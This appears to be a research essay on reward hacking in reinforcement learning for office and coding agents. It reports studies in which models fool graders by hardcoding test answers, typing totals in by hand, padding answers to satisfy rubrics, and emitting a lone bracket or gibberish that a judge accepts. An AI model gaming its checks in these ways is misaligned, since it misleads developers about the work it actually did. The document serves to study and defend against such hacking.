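In a training environment for office work, hundreds of tasks may share the code that opens the files and reports the score. If the model can alter the stored score or read the reference answers, it can pass every task without doing the work. A developer should probably fix such a flaw before adding a missing check to a single invoice task.

### Shortcuts in ledgers, databases and spreadsheets

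Most research on hacking program checks concerns code, but checks of office software can have similar weaknesses:

| What the program checks | How bad work could pass | What a better check could require |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger balances | An unexplained entry covers the difference | Every new entry matches an invoice or bank record |
| No customer record lacks a telephone number | The model invents the missing numbers | Numbers match the source files, and unknown ones stay blank |
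| No duplicate customers remain | The model deletes one of each pair, along with its orders | The remaining record has the orders from both |
| No invoice is overdue | The model changes the due dates | Due dates match the contracts |
| The right totals are in the right cells | The model types in the totals without writing formulas | The totals change correctly when the grader changes a sale |

Some of these attempts would look like fraud if an employee made them, and others like carelessness. A clerk could easily delete a duplicate without noticing that it had orders attached. In Zhang's study, too, many of the wrong programs looked like honest attempts. Looking only for suspicious behaviour would miss many of the false passes that affect training.

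Grading by a program can also encourage guessing. A good bookkeeper asks about an unreadable receipt, but a grader that checks only the final amount gives no credit for asking, while a guess might pass. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern consistent with this on factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had more reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6 per cent against 27.5), but its accuracy on the additional questions it attempted was modest. For office work, a developer could include some unreadable receipts and reward the model for flagging exactly those.

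### Hidden tests

When developers train models on code, they often hide the tests from the model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when coding agents can see and run only some of the tests. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden ones combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping records separately, and a hidden test would require both in one query.

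The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the runs with the largest gaps between the two (the 90th percentile), the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the test inputs in a table.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates how much reward hacking occurred. An agent could build every feature honestly and still fail to make them work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation. Hidden tests are still useful to a developer who wants working software, because they catch incomplete work whatever its cause.

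Hiding tests gives less protection in training, because the model gradually learns from the reward what the tests accept. The developer should therefore reserve some tests that never affect the reward. If scores rise on the rewarded tests but not on the reserved ones, the model may be learning to exploit the grader.

In Zhang's experiment, adding more tests to the reward removed the 8.37-point inflation in the score but hardly improved the model. The benefit might be larger with models that are better at finding loopholes. To test a spreadsheet that has to update with new sales, the developer could change some of the source data after the model has finished, recalculate the workbook and check the new totals. This would catch totals that the model typed in by hand.

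### Checks for unintended changes

To catch damage outside the requested work, the grader can copy the database before the attempt and compare it with the final version. It then fails any attempt that made a change not on a list of permitted changes. This would catch the deleted orders and altered due dates in the examples above, but not an invented telephone number, because filling in that field was part of the assignment.

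The permitted list has to include changes that the software makes by itself, such as timestamps and log entries, or the grader could fail every attempt. The experiments on hacking rates in training used coding tasks, so they don't show how much these comparisons would reduce hacking in office software.

### Adversarial review of graders

A reviewer can also attack the grader by trying to pass without doing the task. In the study of SWE-bench Verified that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a wrong solution that the grader accepted for 18.4 per cent of tasks with one attempt per task, and for 28.5 per cent when it could keep trying. A single attempt therefore missed about a third of the vulnerable tasks that repeated attempts found.

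A review that takes less work can show which tasks to check first. Before training, Zhang collected 16 attempts at each task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of reward each task later gave to such false passes during training. This method needs a better set of tests for comparison, and it can find only mistakes that the model already makes before training.

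Repairs to a grader can introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote tests to close the loopholes, 61.9 per cent of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Running the repaired grader on a correct end state, as *UI-Mate* requires, would catch these defects.

Developers can review rejections as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes that a small language model check mathematical answers that a rule-based program has rejected. Because the model checks only rejected answers, it can't fail an answer the program accepted, but each wrong answer it accepts becomes a false pass.

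A model taught better behaviour beforehand still needs a sound grader. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) taught models to follow written rules or values, then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable graders. The earlier training did not prevent hacking, measured on tasks where the tests contradicted the instructions and a model could pass only by cheating.

### Reproducing and repairing a flaw

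When someone finds a flaw in a program check, they can usually reproduce it. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. One example is enough to demonstrate the error, and a programmer can correct the rule and rerun the example. This works only if the environment is stable. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version, even when the solution was correct.

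Wei and colleagues used this repeatability to improve their checks of desktop applications. They saved the software's final state after each practice run, revised the faulty checking program, and ran it again on the same saved state. Because the model's attempt and the software's state stayed the same, any change in the verdict had to come from the revised checks. Of the 68 errors they repaired this way, 47 took only one round.

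A developer can also rescore old attempts with the repaired program to find which ones earned their reward through the flaw. Keeping one of those attempts as a permanent test of the grader helps prevent later revisions from reintroducing the flaw. Repairing the grader doesn't undo what the model has learned, though, so the developer may have to restart training from a copy saved before the model began exploiting the flaw.

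## Reward hacking when a model grades against a rubric

When a model judge supplies the reward, training can go wrong in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that an answer doesn't meet, or an answer may meet every criterion and still be poor because the rubric leaves out something important. Suppose the rubric requires the town's budget memo to explain how each cut would affect residents. A lenient judge might accept the sentence "Residents may notice some changes," which a careful judge would reject. But if no criterion covers the quality of the evidence, even a careful judge would give full marks to a memo that cites an invented survey of residents.

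If $J$ is the judge's score, $R$ the score that a perfectly accurate judge would give with the same rubric, and $Q$ the score that the work deserves, then

$$J - Q = (J - R) + (R - Q)$$

The first bracket is the judge's error and the second is the rubric's. Training can increase either error, but a better judge can reduce only the first. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related formula, in which the judge's score is the true reward plus a bias and random noise. Hacking then means that training raises the average bias. The paper's examples of bias include a preference for long answers and for answers that include claims of their own correctness.

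### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured the two failures separately. They used GRPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two copies were trained on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one copy got its rewards from a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and the other from a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

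To choose the judges, they compared several models' marks with the majority verdict of a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The false passes below are a share of all criteria:

| Judge | Medical: agreement with panel | Medical: false passes | Science: agreement with panel | Science: false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
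| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o mini (weak judge) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The panel also marked the trained models' answers to 300 test prompts in each field every 25 training steps, but never supplied a reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used its marks to calculate an "exploitation rate", the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejects. For criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits it now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and let $U_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Then

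$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k U_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Suppose there are 100 criteria of equal weight. The judge credits 40 of them at step 100 and 46 at step 125, having withdrawn credit from four and newly credited ten. If the three panel members all reject four of those ten, all accept five and disagree about one, the exploitation rate is 40 per cent. The disputed criterion doesn't count as rejected, which keeps the estimate conservative.

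Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

The starting levels probably reflect chance more than learning. A model writes a different answer each time, so borderline criteria gain and lose credit between checkpoints, and a judge's errors are likely to be concentrated among them. This would explain how the rate could start at 39 per cent when only about 10 per cent of the weak judge's medical marks were false passes. The increase is better evidence of hacking. Random errors might explain part of it, because they would make up more of the new credit if the model was running out of real improvements. But random errors at a constant rate wouldn't keep raising the weak judge's average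 score after the panel's had levelled off, as happened here.

Training with the weak judge still improved the model. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 before training to about 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The copy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 per cent and stayed close to that level. A developer watching only the weak judge's score would have seen no reason to stop at step 200.

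Using larger models did not reduce exploitation of the weak judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

### How reliable is the panel?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers by older models, but had no human marks for the trained models' answers. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy at recognising passes and at recognising fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

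By this measure the panel was no better than the strong judge. The panel may well have been right when all three members rejected a criterion that the strong judge had credited, but some of the 15 to 28 per cent could be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. The weak judge also looks only slightly worse than the others in this comparison, although it led to much worse training. Each setting had only one training run, so part of the difference between runs could be chance.

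The experiment includes a way to find a good stopping point without a panel. The developer shows the model the rubric, lets it write answers, and measures how likely the same model would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token in the two cases, the measure is

$$\Delta = \text{mean}(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}})$$

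The measure is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it. Within each of the four runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The measure can't detect omissions from the rubric, because its target is the answers the model writes to the rubric.

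### What the judges wrongly accepted

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. A criterion for the budget memo might be "Recommends delaying the road repairs and states how much this would save":

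| Type of error | Share of cases | What a judge might wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The memo recommends the delay but gives no figure |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | The memo lists the repairs among the town's less urgent costs, with their price |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | The memo recommends cheaper repairs and states the saving |

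The weak judge produced about seven times as many cases as the strong one, but the mix of cases was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Many of these errors would be hard to notice in a single answer. The memo, for example, does discuss the road repairs.

In a third of all cases, the criterion joined two or more requirements and the judge missed one of them. Splitting such criteria, as *PRBench* requires, might prevent many of these errors, but the experiment didn't test that, and splitting wouldn't help with the other two types.

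### Higher scores for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues studied omissions from the rubric by comparing the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge with those of the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. (The paper's table of verdicts, which excludes ties, gives 86.3 and 82.2 per cent.) Using a better judge wouldn't have removed this conflict, because the same models gave both verdicts.

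When they judged without the rubric, the panel members also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers covered more but were almost three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. In a comparison of all four runs, using the strong judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

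The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

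This imbalance is easy to create because an expert can list ten facts that a good answer should contain, but can't list every false statement that a bad one might. If a longer answer is more likely to include all ten facts and loses little for padding or mistakes, training will favour longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. They didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance to see whether its answers stayed short.

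There is also some reason to doubt the verdict of the judges without the rubric. Their instructions said that a response listing many items with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, so an answer three times as long with the same proportion of errors would score lower. Among the trained model's answers, those that met more of the criteria for included content tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to the number of these criteria met. A long answer with four mistakes may still be worse for a patient than a short one with one mistake. But doctors didn't compare the answers, so 78.4 per cent is the preference of three models with particular instructions.

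The conflict was milder on HealthBench's conversations, where judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57 per cent of the pairs that weren't ties. The difference in the questions is a more likely reason for this figure than HealthBench's rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the milder results with those rubrics, which are more balanced and give 22.5 per cent of their weight to avoiding faults, but they can't explain this figure because neither these judges nor the model in training used them.

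### Cheap judges are not always weak

Other experiments suggest that a judge doesn't have to be expensive to train a model well. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions with different judges, then had three frontier models score the results. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, gave results within 1 point of the best judge on average and captured 95 per cent of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 tasks with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. (Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, which flatters it somewhat.)

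This is compatible with the damage GPT-4o mini did. GPT-OSS-20B is also a small open model, and it agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on about 90 per cent of criteria. Very weak judges also harmed training in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, and one left the smallest model performing well below where it had started.

However, a judge's agreement with a better judge only roughly predicts how well it will work in training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with itself as the judge performed worse afterward, even though its grades agreed with the frontier models' grades about as well as Gemma 4 26B's did. Plesner and colleagues didn't measure hacking directly, and their final scores came from the same kind of rubric as the rewards, so a model that gained points by padding its answers might have appeared to improve.

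A judge's accuracy is tested on the answers a model gives before training, but during training the model can learn to give other answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using mathematics problems and judges that accepted some absurd answers, such as a lone bracket. They first taught a small model to produce these answers occasionally. The model first exploited the trick with the highest product of two rates, how often the model already tried it and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether hacking would occur.

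Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only answer in its group that earns a reward. Before training, a developer could sample the model's answers, especially on hard assignments, and check which bad ones the judge accepts.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A model can exploit a weakness in the grading more easily if the same criterion earns the same points at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random subset of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step. All the answers in a group are graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

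Averaged over many steps, this leaves the direction of training roughly unchanged but makes some rewards noisier. Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's mark on criterion $k$ minus the group's average mark. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the answer's lead over the group has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

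Suppose two answers each lead their group by 10 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth one point each. With $f = 0.5$, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first answer, whose lead vanishes half the time, and about 1.6 for the second. An answer that relies on one trick therefore gets a more variable reward than one that is better in many ways. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of the results.

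The experiments used GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on new medical and science questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's scores were:

| Criteria dropped | Medical: best score | Medical: average late in training | Science: best score | Science: average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
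| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the model trained on full rubrics fell 21.5 points from its best score by step 600, and the model trained with half the criteria dropped fell 16.4. The best scores differed much less, so a developer who stopped each run at its peak would gain little from dropout in medicine and about 2 points in science. Finding the peak requires occasional grading by a stronger judge, which here cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

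The effect is also uncertain for smaller models. For a 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the medical criteria seemed to add 3.0 points late in training, but a second run scored 23.1, almost the same as the 23.2 without dropout. Most of the other settings had only one run.

Some rubrics state a requirement several times in different words. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each is dropped independently half the time, at least one remains in seven steps out of eight. *Rubric Dropout* therefore tested dropping similar criteria together, which raised scores late in training by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than dropping them independently did. The 2.8-point gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but an earlier pair of runs in the same setting favoured independent dropout by 1.1 points, so the advantage there may be chance.

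Randomly removing criteria from a rubric can't make up for a criterion that was never there. If the rubric has no criterion about invented evidence, a memo won't lose marks for inventing it, whichever criteria are kept. Dropping 60 per cent of the medical criteria led to slightly worse results than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

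### Attacking the rubric before training

Fixing omissions requires changing the rubric itself. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that looks for omissions before training. One language model writes a deliberately bad answer that should meet every criterion. The system uses the answer only if the judge gives it full marks and a separate model confirms that it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still in place.

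In one example from RubricArmor, the question is about the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until RubricArmor adds a criterion about the location. RubricArmor can also address vague wording that leads a judge to accept too much.

*Rubric Armor* first tested whether the repaired rubrics could pick the better of two answers. They did so 77.09 per cent of the time, compared with 73.97 per cent for the best competing method and 70.11 per cent for rubrics a model had written in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.69 per cent when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. On one of the benchmarks, the rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average, so the system mostly improved existing criteria.

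In reinforcement learning with three small models, the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Some margins were narrow. For one model, a win rate adjusted for answer length was 42.43 per cent with RubricArmor and 42.15 per cent with the next best method. *Rubric Armor* calls its evidence about reward hacking indirect, because it inferred less hacking from results that were better after controlling for length and style. It didn't track how much false credit the models earned during training. The attacks also depend on a language model's ability to recognise defects, and a model in training may find weaknesses that the attacker missed.

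### Changing the rubric during training

A developer could respond to those weaknesses by updating the rubric as the model changes. For example, if answers become much longer but no more useful, the developer could add a criterion against padding and continue training.

Mahmoud and colleagues list updating the rubric during training as a next step, along with adding criteria for specific faults and changing the weights, but they didn't test any of the three. RubricArmor repairs the rubric only before training, and Rubric Dropout changes which criteria count without rewriting them, so none of these experiments shows how much updating would reduce hacking. The effect might depend on who writes the new criteria. Model-written criteria for faults made no difference in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, but criteria based on faults that have already appeared in training could work better.

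### Are rubrics easier to hack than program checks?

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, claims that a learned reward model is easier to exploit than a program that runs tests, because nobody can flatter a program. This is plausible, and it is a common argument for using program checks wherever possible, but programs can fail too. For example, a ledger check that accepts an unexplained balancing entry has the same kind of omission as a rubric that ignores invented evidence. A program's main advantage is that it applies its rule consistently, which avoids many of a model judge's errors but not errors in the rule itself.

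Published failure rates can't settle the question because they measure different things. The attacker's 28.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified is the share of tasks with a discoverable loophole, whether or not a model in training would find it. The strong medical judge's 15 to 21 per cent measures credit a model actually received, on individual criteria rather than whole tasks.

A checking program's errors are often easier to prove than a model judge's. If a program accepts a ledger entry that no invoice supports, anyone can open the ledger and see the mistake. If a model judge accepts a vague sentence about residents, the developer needs a second opinion, and the second judge may be no more reliable than the first. Omissions from a rubric can be obvious to a person who reads the answers, for example when the answers have tripled in length, but they don't show up in the reward.

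Repairs to a grading program are also more dependable than repairs to a rubric, because the program's verdict on a saved attempt changes only when its rule does. A model judge using a revised rubric might mark the same answer differently on another run, and stricter instructions don't reliably help. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical prompts have about 26 criteria each and more than 300,000 in total, too many to revise by hand. However, a rubric can include criteria that would be very hard to write as a program, such as "contains no invented evidence".

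The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems with different graders. One was a program that compared the final answer with a reference answer. The others added a small model judge that reviewed the answers the program had rejected. The best average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

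| Grader | Best average score | Evidence of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 55.0 | No |
| Program and a general-purpose model judge | 57.3 | No |
| Program and the same judge after training to check answers | 55.6 | Yes |

The specially trained judge was more accurate in tests beforehand. But after about 450 training steps, the model learned to output a lone bracket or a long string of gibberish, which this judge accepted, and the model's real performance collapsed. The general-purpose judge accepted similar nonsense when Huang and colleagues tested it, but the model didn't learn to exploit this during training. A third judge, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, resisted these tricks, and no hacking appeared when it was used in training.

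In this experiment, adding a model judge created a new risk of hacking, but the program alone rejected too many correct answers to be the best grader. The comparison is weaker evidence about office work, because these judges graded answers to short questions against a reference answer, without a rubric, and a program that checks office software may accept wrong work more often than one that checks mathematical answers.

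No published experiment seems to compare how much models hack when they are trained on the same tasks but graded by a program in one case and against a rubric in the other. The claim that rubric-graded work is easier to hack is therefore an inference from separate studies of different models and tasks. Developers also tend to use rubrics for work that is hard to grade by any method, so some of the hacking attributed to rubrics might be due to that difficulty.

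A developer could test the claim with assignments that a program can grade almost completely, such as the expense report with planted errors. One copy of a model would get its reward from the program and another from a judge with a rubric covering the same requirements. Accountants would then grade both copies' reports, without knowing which copy wrote each one, to find the reports that each grader had wrongly passed.

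## How the split changes the number of environments needed

If programs can check only a small part of the economy's work, developers may seem to need more environments to train models on all of it. Anyone who argues this has to accept four claims:

1. Developers will use reinforcement learning for work that no program can check.
2. Practice on checkable tasks doesn't teach a model to do that work well.
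3. Because model judges make errors, a model needs more practice to learn the same amount.
4. More practice takes more environments.

The conclusion would reverse if developers left uncheckable work out of training, because a lower checkable share would then leave them less to train on and they would need fewer environments. In practice, they pay for both kinds of work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that AI companies hire lawyers, doctors and finance professionals through contracting firms to design training tasks, and that these experts may specify the reward with either a strict verifier or a rubric. The other three claims are less certain.

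### Four quantities

Developers need four different things for training, and the checkable share affects each differently, so the number of environments alone doesn't measure the whole effort. In the table, a "judged" task is a training task that a model judge grades.

| What developers need | Typical quantity | Likely effect of a lower checkable share |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | One for hundreds of office tasks, but often one per coding task | Small, if judged and checkable work use the same software |
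| Training tasks | As many as the skills require, with replacements for those the model masters | More, if judged skills take more examples to learn |
| Graders | A program, reference answer or rubric for each task | The same number, but more rubrics and fewer programs |
| Attempts | Tens to thousands per task | More, because of the judge's errors |

The number of environments also depends on what the developer counts as one. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* counts each of WorkForge's 16,665 assignments as an environment because each comes with its own folder, which holds 42 files on average. Under that definition, every new task adds an environment. But a folder of files costs far less than a working copy of Slack, and the same few applications can open the files for thousands of assignments. If the files count as starting materials and the applications as the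 environment, WorkForge has very few environments for its 16,665 tasks.

### What developers pay

Most of the public information about prices comes from the interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. Several interviewees put the price of a training task between $200 and $2,000. A very complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Replicas of applications range from about $20,000 for a website to about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights.

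The lower replica price comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Kourabi and Patel's article, so the two sources aren't independent. Kourabi and Patel also say that OpenAI bought hundreds of these websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, and that developers buy a replica once and reuse it for later models.

A replica that holds 250 training tasks adds $80 to the cost of each task at the low price and $1,200 at the high price. The low price therefore makes little difference to the cost of training, but the high price could more than double the cost of preparing a task.

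*The data industry is still immature* repeats a higher figure, from a report that Anthropic and OpenAI spend over $1 million on a single environment. The figure is second-hand and may include more than the software. A $300,000 replica with 350 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $1 million, so the figure could be consistent with the interviews if it also covers the tasks.

Tasks stop being useful sooner than environments, because a model learns little from a task it nearly always passes. The developer can then write new tasks for the same replica. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent, since those the model always fails may become learnable as it improves.

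Environments may become obsolete too. Jerry Wu runs Halluminate, a start-up that builds simulated environments for financial work. According to Inc. Russia, he estimates that environments have to become about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving the leading models. At that rate, they would have to be 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. Wu has an interest in frequent replacement, but if he is roughly right, developers can't reuse a replica indefinitely, whatever share of tasks can be checked automatically.

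Part of the price covers protection against reward hacking, the interviewees' first concern about quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a task for reward hacking takes "many many iterations." Programs and rubrics both need this work, and the published prices don't separate the two.

### Do judged tasks need their own environments?

The software a worker uses doesn't depend on whether a program can grade the result. The town's budget memo needs a word processor and a spreadsheet, and so does a table of departmental spending that a program can check to the cent. A developer who already has both applications only has to build the task and its rubric to add the memo.

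Some judged work needs no environment. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on about 40,000 medical and scientific questions with rubrics, and the model only had to write an answer. Coding, one of the most checkable fields, often needs a separate environment for each task. One automated pipeline that Kourabi and Patel describe started with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, each with its own installation instructions and tests. A count of environments across all work could therefore be higher for checkable work than for judged work.

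Coding doesn't have to use so many environments, because many tasks can share one. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a survey of automatic methods for building environments, describes a system called SWE-smith that installs a code repository once and then creates hundreds of bugs in it. The repository's existing tests show which bugs break something, so they can also grade the repairs.

The argument that judged tasks need new environments is strongest for work with other people. A developer who wants to train a model to negotiate or counsel clients needs convincing simulated people, which existing copies of office software don't supply. In some customer-service environments in the survey, a second model plays the customer and can act as well as talk, for example by restarting a phone. But developers can give one simulated client many personalities and problems, so they may not need a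 new environment for each task.

Developers also need a variety of software for reasons unrelated to grading. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues built twelve synthetic web applications and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to operate them. The model's average score across fourteen sets of test tasks rose from 36.5 to 67.1 per cent, mainly from imitating a larger model's successful attempts. Adding applications still helped after adding more attempts in the existing ones no longer did.

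*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports diminishing returns from systems that generate a thousand or more environments. The two findings are compatible, since a model probably learns more from a thirteenth application than from a thousand-and-first. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* gives another reason for variety. On a test run in the agent program Claude Code, a model scored 24.2 when trained on attempts made in Claude Code and 16.1 when trained on attempts made in a different agent program.

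Environments can also differ greatly in quality, which a count doesn't show. Pandya and colleagues compared realistic applications with shallow ones that looked convincing but didn't support complete workflows. Training on the shallow versions lowered the model's accuracy on live websites from 80 to 75 per cent, while training on the realistic ones raised it to 85. In another test, repairing a single environment raised the score of the model trained in it from 16.2 to 38.5 per cent. A developer might therefore gain more from repairing ten existing environments than from buying ten new ones.

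The fourth claim therefore seems weak for most office work. Most judged tasks can share environments with checkable work, but those involving people or software that the developer hasn't yet simulated need new ones.

### How many more attempts a noisy grader requires

A noisy grader affects the number of attempts more directly. If it randomly passes a share $a$ of bad outputs and fails a share $b$ of good ones, the gap in average reward between good and bad outputs shrinks from 1 to $1-a-b$.

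To see the effect on training, suppose a model has two ways of approaching a task, one of which succeeds with probability $p$ and the other slightly more often. The grader's errors shrink the difference between their recorded pass rates by the factor $1-a-b$. Chance variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of attempts, so if the rewards are otherwise equally variable, distinguishing the two approaches as clearly as before takes about

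$$\frac{1}{(1-a-b)^2}$$

times as many attempts. With $a = b = 0.1$, this is $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.56$. A comparison that took 64 attempts with a perfect grader would take 100.

This rule works well when the model succeeds about half the time. On hard tasks, the errors also make the rewards more variable, because there are so many bad outputs for the grader to pass by mistake. If $q = a + (1-a-b)p$ is the recorded pass rate, the full ratio is

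$$\frac{n_{\text{noisy}}}{n_{\text{perfect}}} = \frac{1}{(1-a-b)^2} \cdot \frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}$$

| Each error rate | Increase in attempts at 50% success | Increase in attempts at 2% success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 4.0 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 8.2 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 23.7 times |

Barber and Denain's interviewees considered a success rate of about 2 per cent the lowest that was useful. At that rate, if a judge misgrades 10 per cent of both good and bad work, about 84 per cent of the work it passes is bad. These false passes account for almost all the extra attempts the model needs. If the judge's only error were failing 10 per cent of good work, the model would need about 1.1 times as many attempts as with an error-free judge.

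The same errors make it harder to remove impossible tasks. Endless Terminals, a system that generates command-line tasks, gives a leading model 16 attempts at each task and discards any that the model never solves. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, this removes about half of the tasks that survive the earlier checks. If a judge with a 10 per cent false-pass rate graded the attempts, an impossible task would have an 81 per cent chance of passing at least once, so most impossible tasks would stay in the training set.

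Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied how errors affect GRPO. They show that the expected difference in advantage between good and bad attempts is

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = 1-a-b$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. If $J$ is positive, training moves towards good outputs, and in their model it eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader. If $J$ is zero, it goes nowhere, and if $J$ is negative, it moves towards bad outputs. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, its accuracy on new problems rose or fell according to the sign of $J$, as the theory predicts.

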